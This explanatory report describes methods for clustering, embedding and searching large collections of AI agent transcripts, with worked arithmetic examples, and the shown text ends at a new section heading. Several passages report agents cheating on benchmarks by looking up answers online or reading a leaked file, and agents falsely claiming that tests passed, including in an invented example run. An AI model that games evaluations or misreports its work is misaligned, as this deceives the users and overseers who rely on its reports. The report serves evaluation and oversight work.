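# Unsupervised clustering and search over large sets of AI agent runs

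## Why large collections of agent runs need clustering and search

Unsupervised clustering and search help people find out what AI agents did across thousands of recorded attempts at tasks, when the records are too long to read and nobody knows beforehand what they contain. Clustering groups similar records, so a person can look at a few dozen groups before opening any single record. Search finds the records that match a question. "Unsupervised" means the method starts without categories or labeled examples. Evaluators use these methods to learn why an agent fails a test, or whether it passed by cheating. Companies that deploy agents use them to find recurring faults in live service.

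*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code or sending messages. The language model itself only produces text. The software around it, the **scaffold**, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe this loop in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), the model writes a completion, which usually triggers a tool call. The tool's output or error message goes into the next round, and this repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

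A **run** is one complete attempt at a task, from first message to last, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "rollout". A **step** is one message, or one tool call and its result. The **transcript** is the written record of the run. In the short invented run below, a coding agent must fix a function that rejects 29 February as a date.

| Step | Message or tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user describes the bug and asks for a repair that passes the tests | – |
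| 2 | The agent lists the files in the project | Twelve file names |
| 3 | The agent opens the file with the date function | The code |
| 4 | The agent tries to run the tests with the program pytest | "Command not found" |
| 5 | The agent rewrites two lines of the function | File saved |
| 6 | The agent reports that the bug is gone and all tests pass | – |

The benchmark's grader then runs nine tests of its own. Eight pass and one fails, so the run is recorded only as a failure. The transcript also shows that the agent was one test short, that the environment lacked a program the task needed, and that the agent's closing claim about the tests was false.

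### The size of the collections

Large collections of agent runs contain more text than one person can read. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which announces a transcript analysis tool from the nonprofit lab Transluce, notes that running a benchmark of 100 tasks ten times each produces millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks and collected 21,730 runs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 tokens per run. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need some sixty working years to read it all. Some of that text is probably repeated, since scaffolds commonly resend earlier steps with each call, but there would still be too much for one person to read without the repeats.

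The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents built on nine models against 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts per task for each model. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The longer case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, reports that a single attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens.

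Deployed agents produce even more data. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface for one analysis. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests of agent behavior from real usage, is based on about 250,000 sessions. Engineers who run agents in production now want tools that can handle millions of steps.

People who work with transcripts recommend reading a random sample, which saves time and works for common behaviors. But a fault that occurs in one run out of a hundred will be missing from a random sample of fifty about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), even though a collection the size of Kapoor and colleagues' would contain more than two hundred instances. A reader who does find the fault once can't tell from that one instance that it recurs.

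### What a pass rate leaves out

Most benchmarks reduce all this text to a pass rate, the share of runs that the grader accepted. A pass rate is easy to compute and compare, but it doesn't show why the other runs failed, and the reasons often have little to do with ability. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%, and several often gave up on hard tasks. A pass rate counts all of these as failures, just like runs where the agent tried and could not do the task.

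Agents sometimes fail because of their environment. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-4o, working on the beginner-level hacking exercises in InterCode, kept calling programs that weren't installed, much like step 4 above. After they installed the missing packages and turned on network access, the solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. Time limits can also lower scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the benchmark Terminal-Bench with the same scaffold, which looks like a decline in skill. In an analysis on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce traced the drop to time-outs, which occurred in 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's.

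A pass rate also doesn't show how close an agent came to solving a task. An agent that needs only a small hint can score zero out of five, the same as one that has no idea where to begin. After the repairs to InterCode, eleven tasks remained that GPT-4o had failed in all five attempts. Four were broken, including one with a wrong answer key. Of the other seven, the agent solved five once the researchers gave it a hint or corrected a line of its code. In one case, it had copied the octal numbers 063 and 070 as decimals, and it solved the task after the researchers suggested considering other encodings.

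Successful runs need the same scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up the benchmark's answers on the website Hugging Face. On Cybench, a harder set of hacking challenges, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found four cases, three with GPT-5 and one with o3, in which the agent solved the challenge using a solution it had found online. Meng and colleagues found a Cybench task whose answer was in a configuration file the agent could open. Without the leak, the agent failed all ten attempts. These cases are few and may not change a ranking, but the problem has persisted as models improve. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

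Kirgis and colleagues give the most thorough audit of a single benchmark, the airline customer-service part of τ-Bench. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both figures come to about ten tasks, because agents had almost never solved the flawed tasks reliably. The audit also found that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two agents had roughly equal scores.

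Kirgis and colleagues argue that transcripts need better reading because benchmark designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find, though they grant that better benchmarks would be enough in theory. The leaked configuration file supports their argument, since it got in by accident when someone moved the benchmark to new software. Better benchmarks would help little with agents in live service, where there is often no answer key to improve. Some faults there do not even make a run fail. An agent that looks up the same unchanging fact at the start of every run wastes a few steps each time, and only someone who compares thousands of runs will notice.

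### Checking, sorting and discovering

People ask three quite different things of a pile of transcripts, and tools that do one of them well may be useless for another.

*Checking* starts from a behavior that somebody has already named. CAISI gives a language model a rubric that describes each known kind of cheating, with examples of what counts, and has it score every transcript. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* offers ready-made scanners of the same type, including one for refusals and one for signs that a model suspects it is being evaluated. Keyword searches are cruder, and their results depend heavily on the wording. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. The search caught a few, but reading by hand then turned up clear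 refusals that used none of those words.

*Sorting*, or classification, assigns runs or steps to a fixed list of categories. In *Transect* (2026), a system for reviewing long evaluations, the user defines the categories and a language model applies them to the transcript. *TraceDance* has a catalog of 28 behavior families, one of which is claiming that tests passed without having run any, as the agent did in step 6. A fixed list makes counts comparable across months and models, but it can't identify behaviors that nobody listed. CAISI's rubric sensibly includes an "other" category for these, but someone still has to work out what ends up in it.

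*Discovery* derives the categories from the data. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a 2026 paper on agent evaluation, has a model describe each run's behavior in free text, then merges the descriptions into at most eight general categories. *Gym-Anything* (2026) analyzes 2,981 runs by agents operating ordinary desktop software. The model that wrote the descriptions was not given a list of categories or told which runs had passed, so a failing score could not bias its description of a run. One pattern in the descriptions was "access blockers", such as failed logins and unreachable services, which took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in successful ones.

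That gap may mean that blocked access causes failure, or only that hard tasks involve more logins. Automated discovery also misses some failure modes that people already know about. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the categories that its automated method found in six collections with lists of failure modes that people had drawn up. The method recovered between 73% and 91% of the human entries and added patterns that the lists lacked.

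In practice, the results of one job are often used in another. The fixed catalog in *TraceDance* began as discovery. One model extracted possible problems from 20,000 reserved sessions, a stronger one grouped them, and people chose which groups to keep. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, treats detecting abnormal behavior, diagnosing a failure and assessing how well a run went as separate tasks. Each of these can be done on a single run. Discovery differs mainly in that it needs many runs, because a category that nobody has named yet only shows up across them. This report covers this kind of discovery and the search that supports it.

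### Embeddings, similarity and clusters

To group texts, a computer needs a measure of how similar two of them are. Counting shared words works poorly, as the search for refusals showed. The usual alternative is an **embedding**, a list of numbers that represents a text. A trained model produces these lists, giving similar numbers to texts it treats as similar. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which can be interpreted on its own, but an invented example needs only two per text.

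| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A. "The test program was missing, so the agent never ran the tests." | (4, 3) |
| B. "With pytest unavailable, the agent skipped verification." | (3, 4) |
| C. "The agent paid for the flight with the wrong credit card." | (4, −3) |

Each pair of numbers gives a point on a sheet of graph paper, and one can draw an arrow to it from the origin. **Cosine similarity** measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. To compute it, multiply the numbers position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together:

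cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

All three vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarities are (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 for A and B, (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28 for A and C, and (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 for B and C. A and B are near neighbors even though they share almost no content words.

A **cluster** is a group of runs, steps or summaries that a method has formed without predefined categories. A and B would form one cluster, and C would be outside it. A person or, more often, a language model then reads some of the members and writes a cluster label, such as "missing test software".

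The embedding model has no information about which kind of similarity the analyst cares about. Take a fourth text, "The test program ran, and the agent's repair failed the tests." It shares A's subject and most of its vocabulary, so its embedding could easily be closer to A's than B's is, even though the failure has a different cause. An analyst who wanted to know why runs fail would then get a cluster of runs that involve testing but failed for different reasons, under a label that sounds like an explanation.

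### Where the methods came from

From around 2000, researchers developed topic modeling, which finds recurring themes in large document collections from words that tend to occur together. By 2024, systems such as TopicGPT and LLooM were using language models to propose and describe the themes. In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues applied this approach to chatbot conversations in *Clio*, grouping up to a million at a time to find uses and abuses that Anthropic had not thought to look for. In March 2025, Docent brought summaries, search and clustering to agent transcripts. By February 2026, Anthropic was clustering individual tool calls as well as chats. Newer tools combine these operations. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) describes pipelines in which a database query selects runs, a language model reads them, and further queries work on the model's output. In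 the technical report *Taxi* (November 2026), Dar pairs clusters of steps with direct text queries and has a coding agent decide which to use next.

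## What is compared: whole runs, single steps or written summaries

An analyst can compare full transcripts, single steps, summaries that a language model writes, or **activations**, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. This choice determines much of what clustering can find, because no method can separate two runs on a detail that their descriptions leave out. The example sentences above, about the missing test program and the wrong credit card, were already one-line summaries of what went wrong in each run.

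| Unit | Keeps | Loses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message and result, in order | Focus: task text and tool output drown out the reason for failure | No writing, but most runs exceed an embedding model's limit |
| Single step | The exact action and its result | What came before and after | Dozens of items per run |
| Written summary | A readable answer to one question | Whatever the question didn't cover | At least one model pass over every run, plus some errors |
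| Activations | Signals that the text may not show | Readability | Access to a model's internals |

### Full transcripts and single steps

A full transcript holds all the evidence, so it is the best source for checking a finding, but its embedding is a poor basis for comparing runs. Most of the text in a coding run is source code, file listings and error messages, and two runs on the same project share much of it whether they passed or failed. Transcripts can also be too long to embed whole. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large accepts about 8,000 tokens, whereas the runs in Kapoor and colleagues' collection averaged 115,000. An analyst would have to split a run of that length into about fifteen pieces and average their embeddings, which further obscures the differences between runs.

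Single steps are short enough to embed, but some behaviors can't be recognized from one step. Dubois and colleagues point out that a tool time-out shows up in one tool call, while recognizing an inconsistency requires the whole conversation. In the run about 29 February, the agent's claim that all tests pass looks honest unless the reader has seen that the test program was missing. Splitting runs into steps also creates many more items to group. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, counted 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions, about sixty per session.

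Putting labeled steps back in order recovers some of the context. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a tool that assigns behavior categories to every turn. In one software repair, four labels together showed that the agent acknowledged it should verify its fix, recognized that it couldn't, and submitted it anyway. Clustering the turns separately would have split that pattern across several groups.

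### Summaries that answer one question

A summary of the whole run is not much better for grouping than the transcript, because its embedding still mixes the task, the tools and the outcome. The usual remedy is a facet prompt, which has a model describe a single attribute of the run, or **facet**, in a sentence or two. Tamkin and colleagues, for instance, grouped chats by the task the user had set. A program can extract some facets without a model, such as the number of turns or which tools the agent called.

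Cost depends mostly on length. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a complete analysis of 100,000 chats costs $48.81. Agent runs are much longer, so at an assumed price of 25 cents per million tokens, having a model read 100,000 runs of 115,000 tokens each would cost about $2,900. The analyst would pay that again for every question asked in a separate pass.

The choice of question decides which runs end up together. Take the failed date repair again, and suppose that the one test it failed involved 29 February 1900. That date never existed, because century years are leap years only if they divide by 400, but the agent's repair accepted every fourth year. The table compares this run with three other invented ones:

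- **Date parser:** an agent repaired a different date function, ran the tests and passed.
- **Payment form:** an agent added a button, couldn't run the tests and reported that they passed. The button stayed hidden on small screens.
- **Sales tax:** an agent ran its tests on a tax calculator but overlooked that books are exempt.

The numbers are made-up cosine similarities between the runs' answers to the same question.

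| Question | Answer for the failed date repair | Date parser | Payment form | Sales tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | "Repair a function that handles dates wrongly." | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| What did the agent do? | "Edited code without running tests, then reported that they passed." | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Why did it fail? | "The code followed a general rule and missed an exception to it." | – | 0.37 | 0.90 |

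Each question gives the date repair a different nearest neighbor. The date parser is missing from the last row because it didn't fail. A reader can take the first two answers from the transcript, but the third takes judgment. It could equally have blamed the missing test program, since the agent might have caught its mistake by running the tests, and that answer would move the run next to others with broken environments. If the third answer had mentioned leap years, its embedding would probably have been closer to those of other date problems, so it helps to tell the summarizer to leave out the subject of the task.

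### Transcripts too long for one pass

Some runs are too long for a model to summarize in one go. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the complete transcripts of 548 runs by question-answering agents. Even with up to twenty attempts per run, the model produced no usable summary for 99 runs (18%), and in the worst of five groups it failed on 34.5%. Some inputs exceeded the 250,000-token limit of the researchers' free plan. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, which is one reason Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting transcripts into smaller units.

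One way to summarize a long run is to split it into pieces, summarize each one and merge the results. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions in podcast interviews, had GPT-4.1 split each conversation where the topic changed. Two other models summarized the speaker's views, and GPT-4.1 then checked both summaries against the full transcript and combined them. The check is valuable, but it still requires a model that can process the whole transcript. Agent runs can naturally be split between phases, such as exploring, editing and testing.

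The other way is to carry a running summary forward and update it with each new piece. Agents do this themselves when their history exceeds the model's input limit. A model condenses the older steps, and the agent continues from the summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 such summaries from a widely used tool, containing 26,881 entries. Another model searched the tool results and the previous summary for the source of each entry and found none for 17.9%. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 21.0% for decisions and 67.7% for open to-dos. It was 86.1% for pending user requests, but that figure is hard to interpret because the user's own instructions did not count as a source.

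These summaries were meant to help an agent continue, and their prompts asked for plans, which no tool result can confirm. An analyst can avoid most of this problem by asking only for what happened. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary contained about four, so checking only the first summary would not have helped. This matters for any summary written in pieces.

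Bad running summaries can also cause failures. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted a tool result. In one run, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary shortened this to sending "the movie list", and the agent sent every title in the note.

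### Citing steps and hiding the outcome

Summarizers sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise making the model cite the relevant lines, which reduces such claims and shows a person where to check. *CoLFA* (2026), a system for finding the cause of failures, keeps the original step number and author on every entry of its condensed overview. *Insights Generator* (2026) requires a verbatim quote for each piece of evidence. A program can check that a quote exists, but a reader has to judge whether it supports the claim.

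Vineis and colleagues built a summary pipeline around citations. A model first splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled and points to the supporting evidence in the transcript. An ordinary program discards proposals whose pointers refer to a missing record or the wrong kind of record. A model then writes the summary from the remaining proposals.

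Human raters checked the summaries of 32 sampled runs against the transcripts and judged 12 of the 26 available one-prompt summaries unfaithful, but none of the 32 from the pipeline. They also rated 73% of the one-prompt summaries reasonably complete, including some of the unfaithful ones. The sample and the model were both small, and stronger models probably do better. *SLS-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models on summarizing server logs from 90 simulated incidents. The leading models wrote usable summaries, though slowly and at considerable cost, and open-weight models were far behind.

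In Vineis and colleagues' study, a second model graded the summaries much too leniently. It approved the overall quality of 83% of the one-prompt summaries, while humans approved 22%. It did better on faithfulness when it could compare each summary with the pipeline's step-by-step report, and flagged 14 of the 16 summaries that humans had called unfaithful.

Even with citations, a summarizer can fit its account of a run to the known result. A model that knows a run failed will look for a cause, and most long runs contain a failed command or an odd decision that could pass for one. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 failed runs and required it to name at least one likely error step. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of named steps that were real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that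 were named). GPT-5 scored 0.18, while picking a step at random scored 0.26.

It is safer to have the model describe the run without knowing the outcome, as *Gym-Anything* did, and to compare passes with failures afterwards. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) tells its summarizer to describe observable actions and edits and not to infer whether they were correct. But it supplies both the benchmark's reference solution and the agent's, so the model could often work out the result by comparing them. The prompt in *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, forbids the model to invent tools or evidence and has it mark runs that show little of either. It then asks where a wrong run probably went wrong, which invites the kind of after-the-fact explanation that a blind summary avoids. Hiding the score also doesn't help when the transcript reveals the result,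 for instance in a final error message.

### How summaries go wrong

In the best measurements, invented details are uncommon in summaries but common enough to matter. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, had small open-weight models summarize their own work on synthetic tasks, where a separate record listed what the agent was allowed to do. Two AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's. The true rates are probably higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple rule had flagged, and human readers who checked a sample found more errors than the AI readers did.

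At a rate of 2.4%, a collection the size of Kapoor and colleagues' would contain about 500 such summaries. They could easily form their own cluster, because invented details tend to repeat. In Chu's first set of tasks, 61 of the 64 confirmed restrictions came from three task templates, and most were about needing approval to publish on an internal wiki. Much of this came from one vague sentence in the instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a more precise one cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks.

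Summarizers also repeat the agent's own account as fact. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agent's closing report mentioned only about one action in eleven. The account can also be wrong. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. When agents had departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. The researchers checked 99 claims from such reports against the logs and found support for 36% of them, while a model given the same job marked 67% as supported.

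Other studies find the same problem. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building and editing other agents. In the editing part, 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a working agent included at least one claim that conflicted with the logs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misalignment between developer and agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds, so a passing score doesn't show that the report is accurate. An analyst can withhold the closing message from the summarizer, or mark which text came from the agent and which from its tools, as Vineis and colleagues do.

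A summary can also be accurate but leave out the decisive step. In the hacking exercise described earlier, GPT-4o copied octal numbers as decimals. The summary "the agent decoded the numbers and submitted a wrong answer" would have been true, but useless because it omits that mistake. Models have been poor at spotting such steps. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, even the best reasoning models of 2025 identified the decisive error less than 15% of the time.

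The opposite mistake is to report ordinary events as problems. Chu's rule flagged 289 summaries for false approvals, but readers confirmed only 39. Most of the others had correctly stated that an action needed no approval or that a request was still pending. Agents also run many searches that find nothing, as a normal part of exploring. When Yeh and colleagues labeled errors by hand, they counted repeating a failed search as a mistake, but not the failed search itself. A summarizer needs a rule like this in its prompt, or it will fill the collection with "failed searches" that did not affect the outcome.

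### Letting a model choose the questions

A facet prompt returns only information that its question covers, and somebody has to think of the question. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also had a model propose the questions. They worked with chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but the method could also be used on agent runs.

GPT-4o read the reasoning of three models on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. It listed criteria on which the reasoning could differ, each with two opposite strategies, such as working top-down or bottom-up. This gave 4,057 criteria, many of them near-duplicates. The researchers embedded the criteria, not the answers, and repeatedly merged the most similar ones. They stopped at six clusters, based on a standard measure of how well clusters separate. The most central criterion in each cluster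 represented that cluster, and two of these were "verification focus" and "reasoning type". GPT-4o then wrote a rubric for each of the six criteria and assigned every answer to one of the two strategies. This reduced each chain of thought to six binary values.

Since the method clusters criteria, two answers can't be grouped together merely because both are about chemistry. The subject still has some influence because it affects which criteria the model proposes. On safety tests, for example, the model proposed censorship versus open discussion. Reducing 4,057 criteria to six also discards a lot of detail, so an analyst looking for a fault in one run out of a hundred would probably miss it.

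Four annotators each looked at 25 answers and found the results reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on four behaviors that earlier researchers had fixed in advance. This shows that the descriptions are plausible, but not that they are correct. Stronger evidence comes from telling the models to use the strategies associated with correct answers. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, and to 81.0% when a classifier picked the strategy for each question. But the researchers tried the new instructions only on questions that the models had first got wrong, so part of the gain may come from a second try.

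### Internal activations

Yeh and colleagues use the model's internal activations instead of written descriptions. Their method learns what these activations look like in successful runs and flags the steps of a failed run that deviate. They first recorded the activations of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as it worked on tool-use tasks from the benchmark MCP-Atlas. They then averaged the activations over each step and compressed the result to 64 numbers, which they call h.

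They then trained a small network on about 80 successful runs. It treats a run as a smooth curve X through the step vectors and keeps an internal state z, which changes as the curve does:

dz = f(u, z) dX

Here u is the position in the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and f is the part the network learns. From z, the network reconstructs what each step's vector should be, written ĥ. The anomaly score of a step is the squared distance between the two:

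score = |h − ĥ|²

If each step were represented by two numbers instead of 64, a step at (4, 1) that the network reconstructed as (4, 3) would score 0² + 2² = 4. The method flags a step if it scores higher than 80% of the steps in successful runs that the researchers had set aside.

| Method | F1, tool-use runs (MCP-Atlas) | F1, runs by teams of agents (Who&When) |
|---|---|---|
| One step at random | 0.255 | 0.137 |
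| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.411 | – |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.435 | 0.211 |

The method beat GPT-5 on both benchmarks, though GPT-5 was about a year old by then and got only a single prompt. The method takes 7 milliseconds per run, plus about a second if the activations weren't saved, while GPT-5 takes about 40 seconds. Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector that scores each step separately, did nearly as well as this method, so modeling the whole path seems to add little on MCP-Atlas.

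This method could be difficult to scale to long runs. The failed runs from MCP-Atlas averaged seven steps and about 4,000 tokens. By design, the threshold flags about a fifth of the steps in a normal run, so a sixty-step coding session would produce about twelve false alarms. Providers of closed models generally don't expose activations, but the researchers lost little accuracy when they had a different, open model read the transcripts instead.

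An unusual step is also not always the cause of a failure, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. In one run, the agent went wrong at step 1, when it failed to find the right tool for opening a file. The method gave that step a low score and instead flagged step 11, where the agent reported that it could not open the file.

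## Grouping runs by distance between embeddings

Once every run, step or summary has an embedding, an algorithm can group the whole collection by distance alone, without a language model reading anything more. The usual choice is **k-means**, an old and simple algorithm that divides the embeddings into k clusters. The analyst picks k. Each cluster has a center μ, the average of its members, and k-means looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance between the embeddings and their centers:

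J = Σⱼ Σₓ |x − μⱼ|²

The first sum runs over the clusters, and the second over the embeddings x in cluster j. Trying every possible division would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with k guesses for the centers and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every embedding to the nearest center.
2. Move every center to the average of its new members.

Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change. Here it divides six numbers into two clusters, starting with centers at 2 and 3.

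| Round | Centers | Clusters | New centers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | {1, 2} and {3, 10, 11, 12} | 1.5 and 9 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 9 | {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12} | 2 and 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 11 | No change | 2 and 11 | 4 |

The centers settle at 2 and 11, in the middle of the two obvious groups, although both started in the lower one.

The procedure is the same with real embeddings, except that each center is a list of hundreds of numbers. K-means uses straight-line distance, not cosine similarity, but the two rank neighbors identically if all embeddings have length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. With the embeddings of the earlier example sentences scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 0.08 between the two sentences about the missing test program and 1.44 between sentence A and the one about the credit card.

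### Outliers and the number of clusters

K-means handles outliers poorly. Suppose the collection gains a seventh value, 30, which could represent one run unlike any other. If 30 joins the upper group, that group's center rises to 15.75 and J is 274.75. If 30 gets its own cluster and the other six values share one, J is only 125.5. The second division is therefore better by the k-means criterion, even though it merges the two real groups.

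The algorithm doesn't always find that division. Starting from 2 and 3 again, it would stop at 274.75, because every value would already be assigned to its nearest center. Analysts usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J, which in this case would replace the useful clusters with the useless ones.

A third cluster solves the problem, but the analyst has to know to ask for it. J can't settle the matter alone, since it keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every value has its own cluster. One common rule is to plot J against k and look for the "elbow", where the curve stops dropping steeply. Another uses the **silhouette score**, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define for a single point as

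s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. With three clusters, the value 3 has a = 1.5 and b = 8, so s = 0.81. A point alone in its cluster scores 0. The table gives the lowest possible J for each k and the average silhouette of the clustering that achieves it.

| k | Best division | J | Average silhouette |
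|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All seven values | 598.9 | – |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12}, {30} | 125.5 | 0.63 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3}, {10, 11, 12}, {30} | 4 | 0.73 |
| 4 | As above, with one trio split | 2.5 | 0.43 |

Both rules pick three clusters. They give a much vaguer answer when runs shade into one another, because the curve then bends gradually.

Outliers take up whole clusters in practice too. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applied k-means and the elbow rule to the answers of an agent that decides access requests. Of the five clusters, one held 58 answers, one held 37, and the other three held one each. The researchers treated those three as negligible, which is reasonable for comparing the two common outcomes, but someone looking for rare misbehavior should read those three runs first.

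Other rules for choosing k build in assumptions about what a cluster should be. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that work in teams, grouped 700 descriptions of failed runs into 16 clusters. The researchers chose 16 because it was the smallest number at which a single family of tasks dominated each cluster. This rule ties clusters to tasks, so a habit such as ignoring a partner's message would probably be split across several clusters, one for each kind of task in which it occurred.

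An analyst can also limit how wide a cluster may become and let the number follow. *MEGA* (2026), a system that turns past agent sessions into lessons for later ones, does this with an algorithm called BIRCH. For each cluster, BIRCH stores only the number of members N, their sum LS and the sum of their squares SS. These are enough to compute the cluster's radius R:

R² = SS/N − |LS/N|²

For the values 1, 2 and 3, the stored numbers are 3, 6 and 14, and R is 0.82. Adding 10 would change them to 4, 16 and 114 and raise R to 3.54, so with a limit of 2, the value 10 would start a new cluster. Someone has to set this limit, and a tighter one produces more "behaviors" from the same sessions, although *MEGA* presents the method as a way to avoid having to know the number of behaviors in advance. *MEGA* also sorts sessions by subject first and runs BIRCH within each subject, so that subject matter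 has less influence on the final groups. This may be more useful for agent runs.

### Leaving some runs out

K-means assigns every run to a cluster, while density-based clustering groups runs whose embeddings are crowded together and leaves isolated runs unassigned. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) provides a fast algorithm for HDBSCAN, a widely used density-based method.

HDBSCAN first measures how crowded each point's surroundings are. A point's core distance is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbor, where the analyst chooses m. With m = 2, the core distance is 1 or 2 for each of the six ordinary values and 19 for the value 30. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

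d(a, b) = max(core(a), core(b), |a − b|)

This pushes isolated points further away, so they can't bridge two dense groups. The method then links all the points by the shortest possible connections and removes the links from longest to shortest. In the example, it first removes the link to 30, which has length 19, and then the link between 3 and 10, which has length 7. This leaves two groups of three points, each held together by links of length 2.

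A piece counts as a cluster only if it meets a minimum size. If the minimum is three, the point 30 is too small on its own and becomes noise. HDBSCAN then keeps the groups that last over the widest range of densities, where density is one divided by link length. The large group lasts until density reaches 1/7, or about 0.14, while the trios last from there to 0.5. HDBSCAN therefore returns {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12} and leaves 30 unassigned, without requiring anyone to choose the number of clusters.

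Researchers disagree about whether k-means or HDBSCAN suits conversations better. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) tried both on chatbot data and rejected k-means because it forced texts into clusters that didn't fit them. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked "surprisingly well" because their conversations formed a continuum with few natural gaps. HDBSCAN needs those gaps, so on a continuum it may leave much of the data unassigned or return one huge cluster. Agent runs probably include both tight groups, such as identical error messages, and continuums, such as the reasons for bad decisions.

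The minimum cluster size also limits how rare a behavior can be and still form a cluster. With a minimum of 15, a fault that occurred in ten runs would normally count as noise. The unassigned runs are therefore worth sampling, but they don't form a group of their own. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which represents runs as sequences of clustered steps, puts all unassigned steps into one outlier state, so two runs that pass through it may have nothing in common there. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) instead moves each unassigned item to the nearest cluster. That makes sense if every requirement needs a test, but for agent runs it would add back the poorly fitting runs that HDBSCAN had removed.

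Changing the settings also changes the clusters. *ProbeLLM* (2026) ran HDBSCAN on models' failures under several settings and measured how consistently pairs of failures stayed together, counting only pairs that shared a cluster under at least one setting. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models. The researchers consider this largely stable, which seems generous for the lower averages, since pairs grouped under one setting were separated under many of the others.

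### Reading a map of clusters

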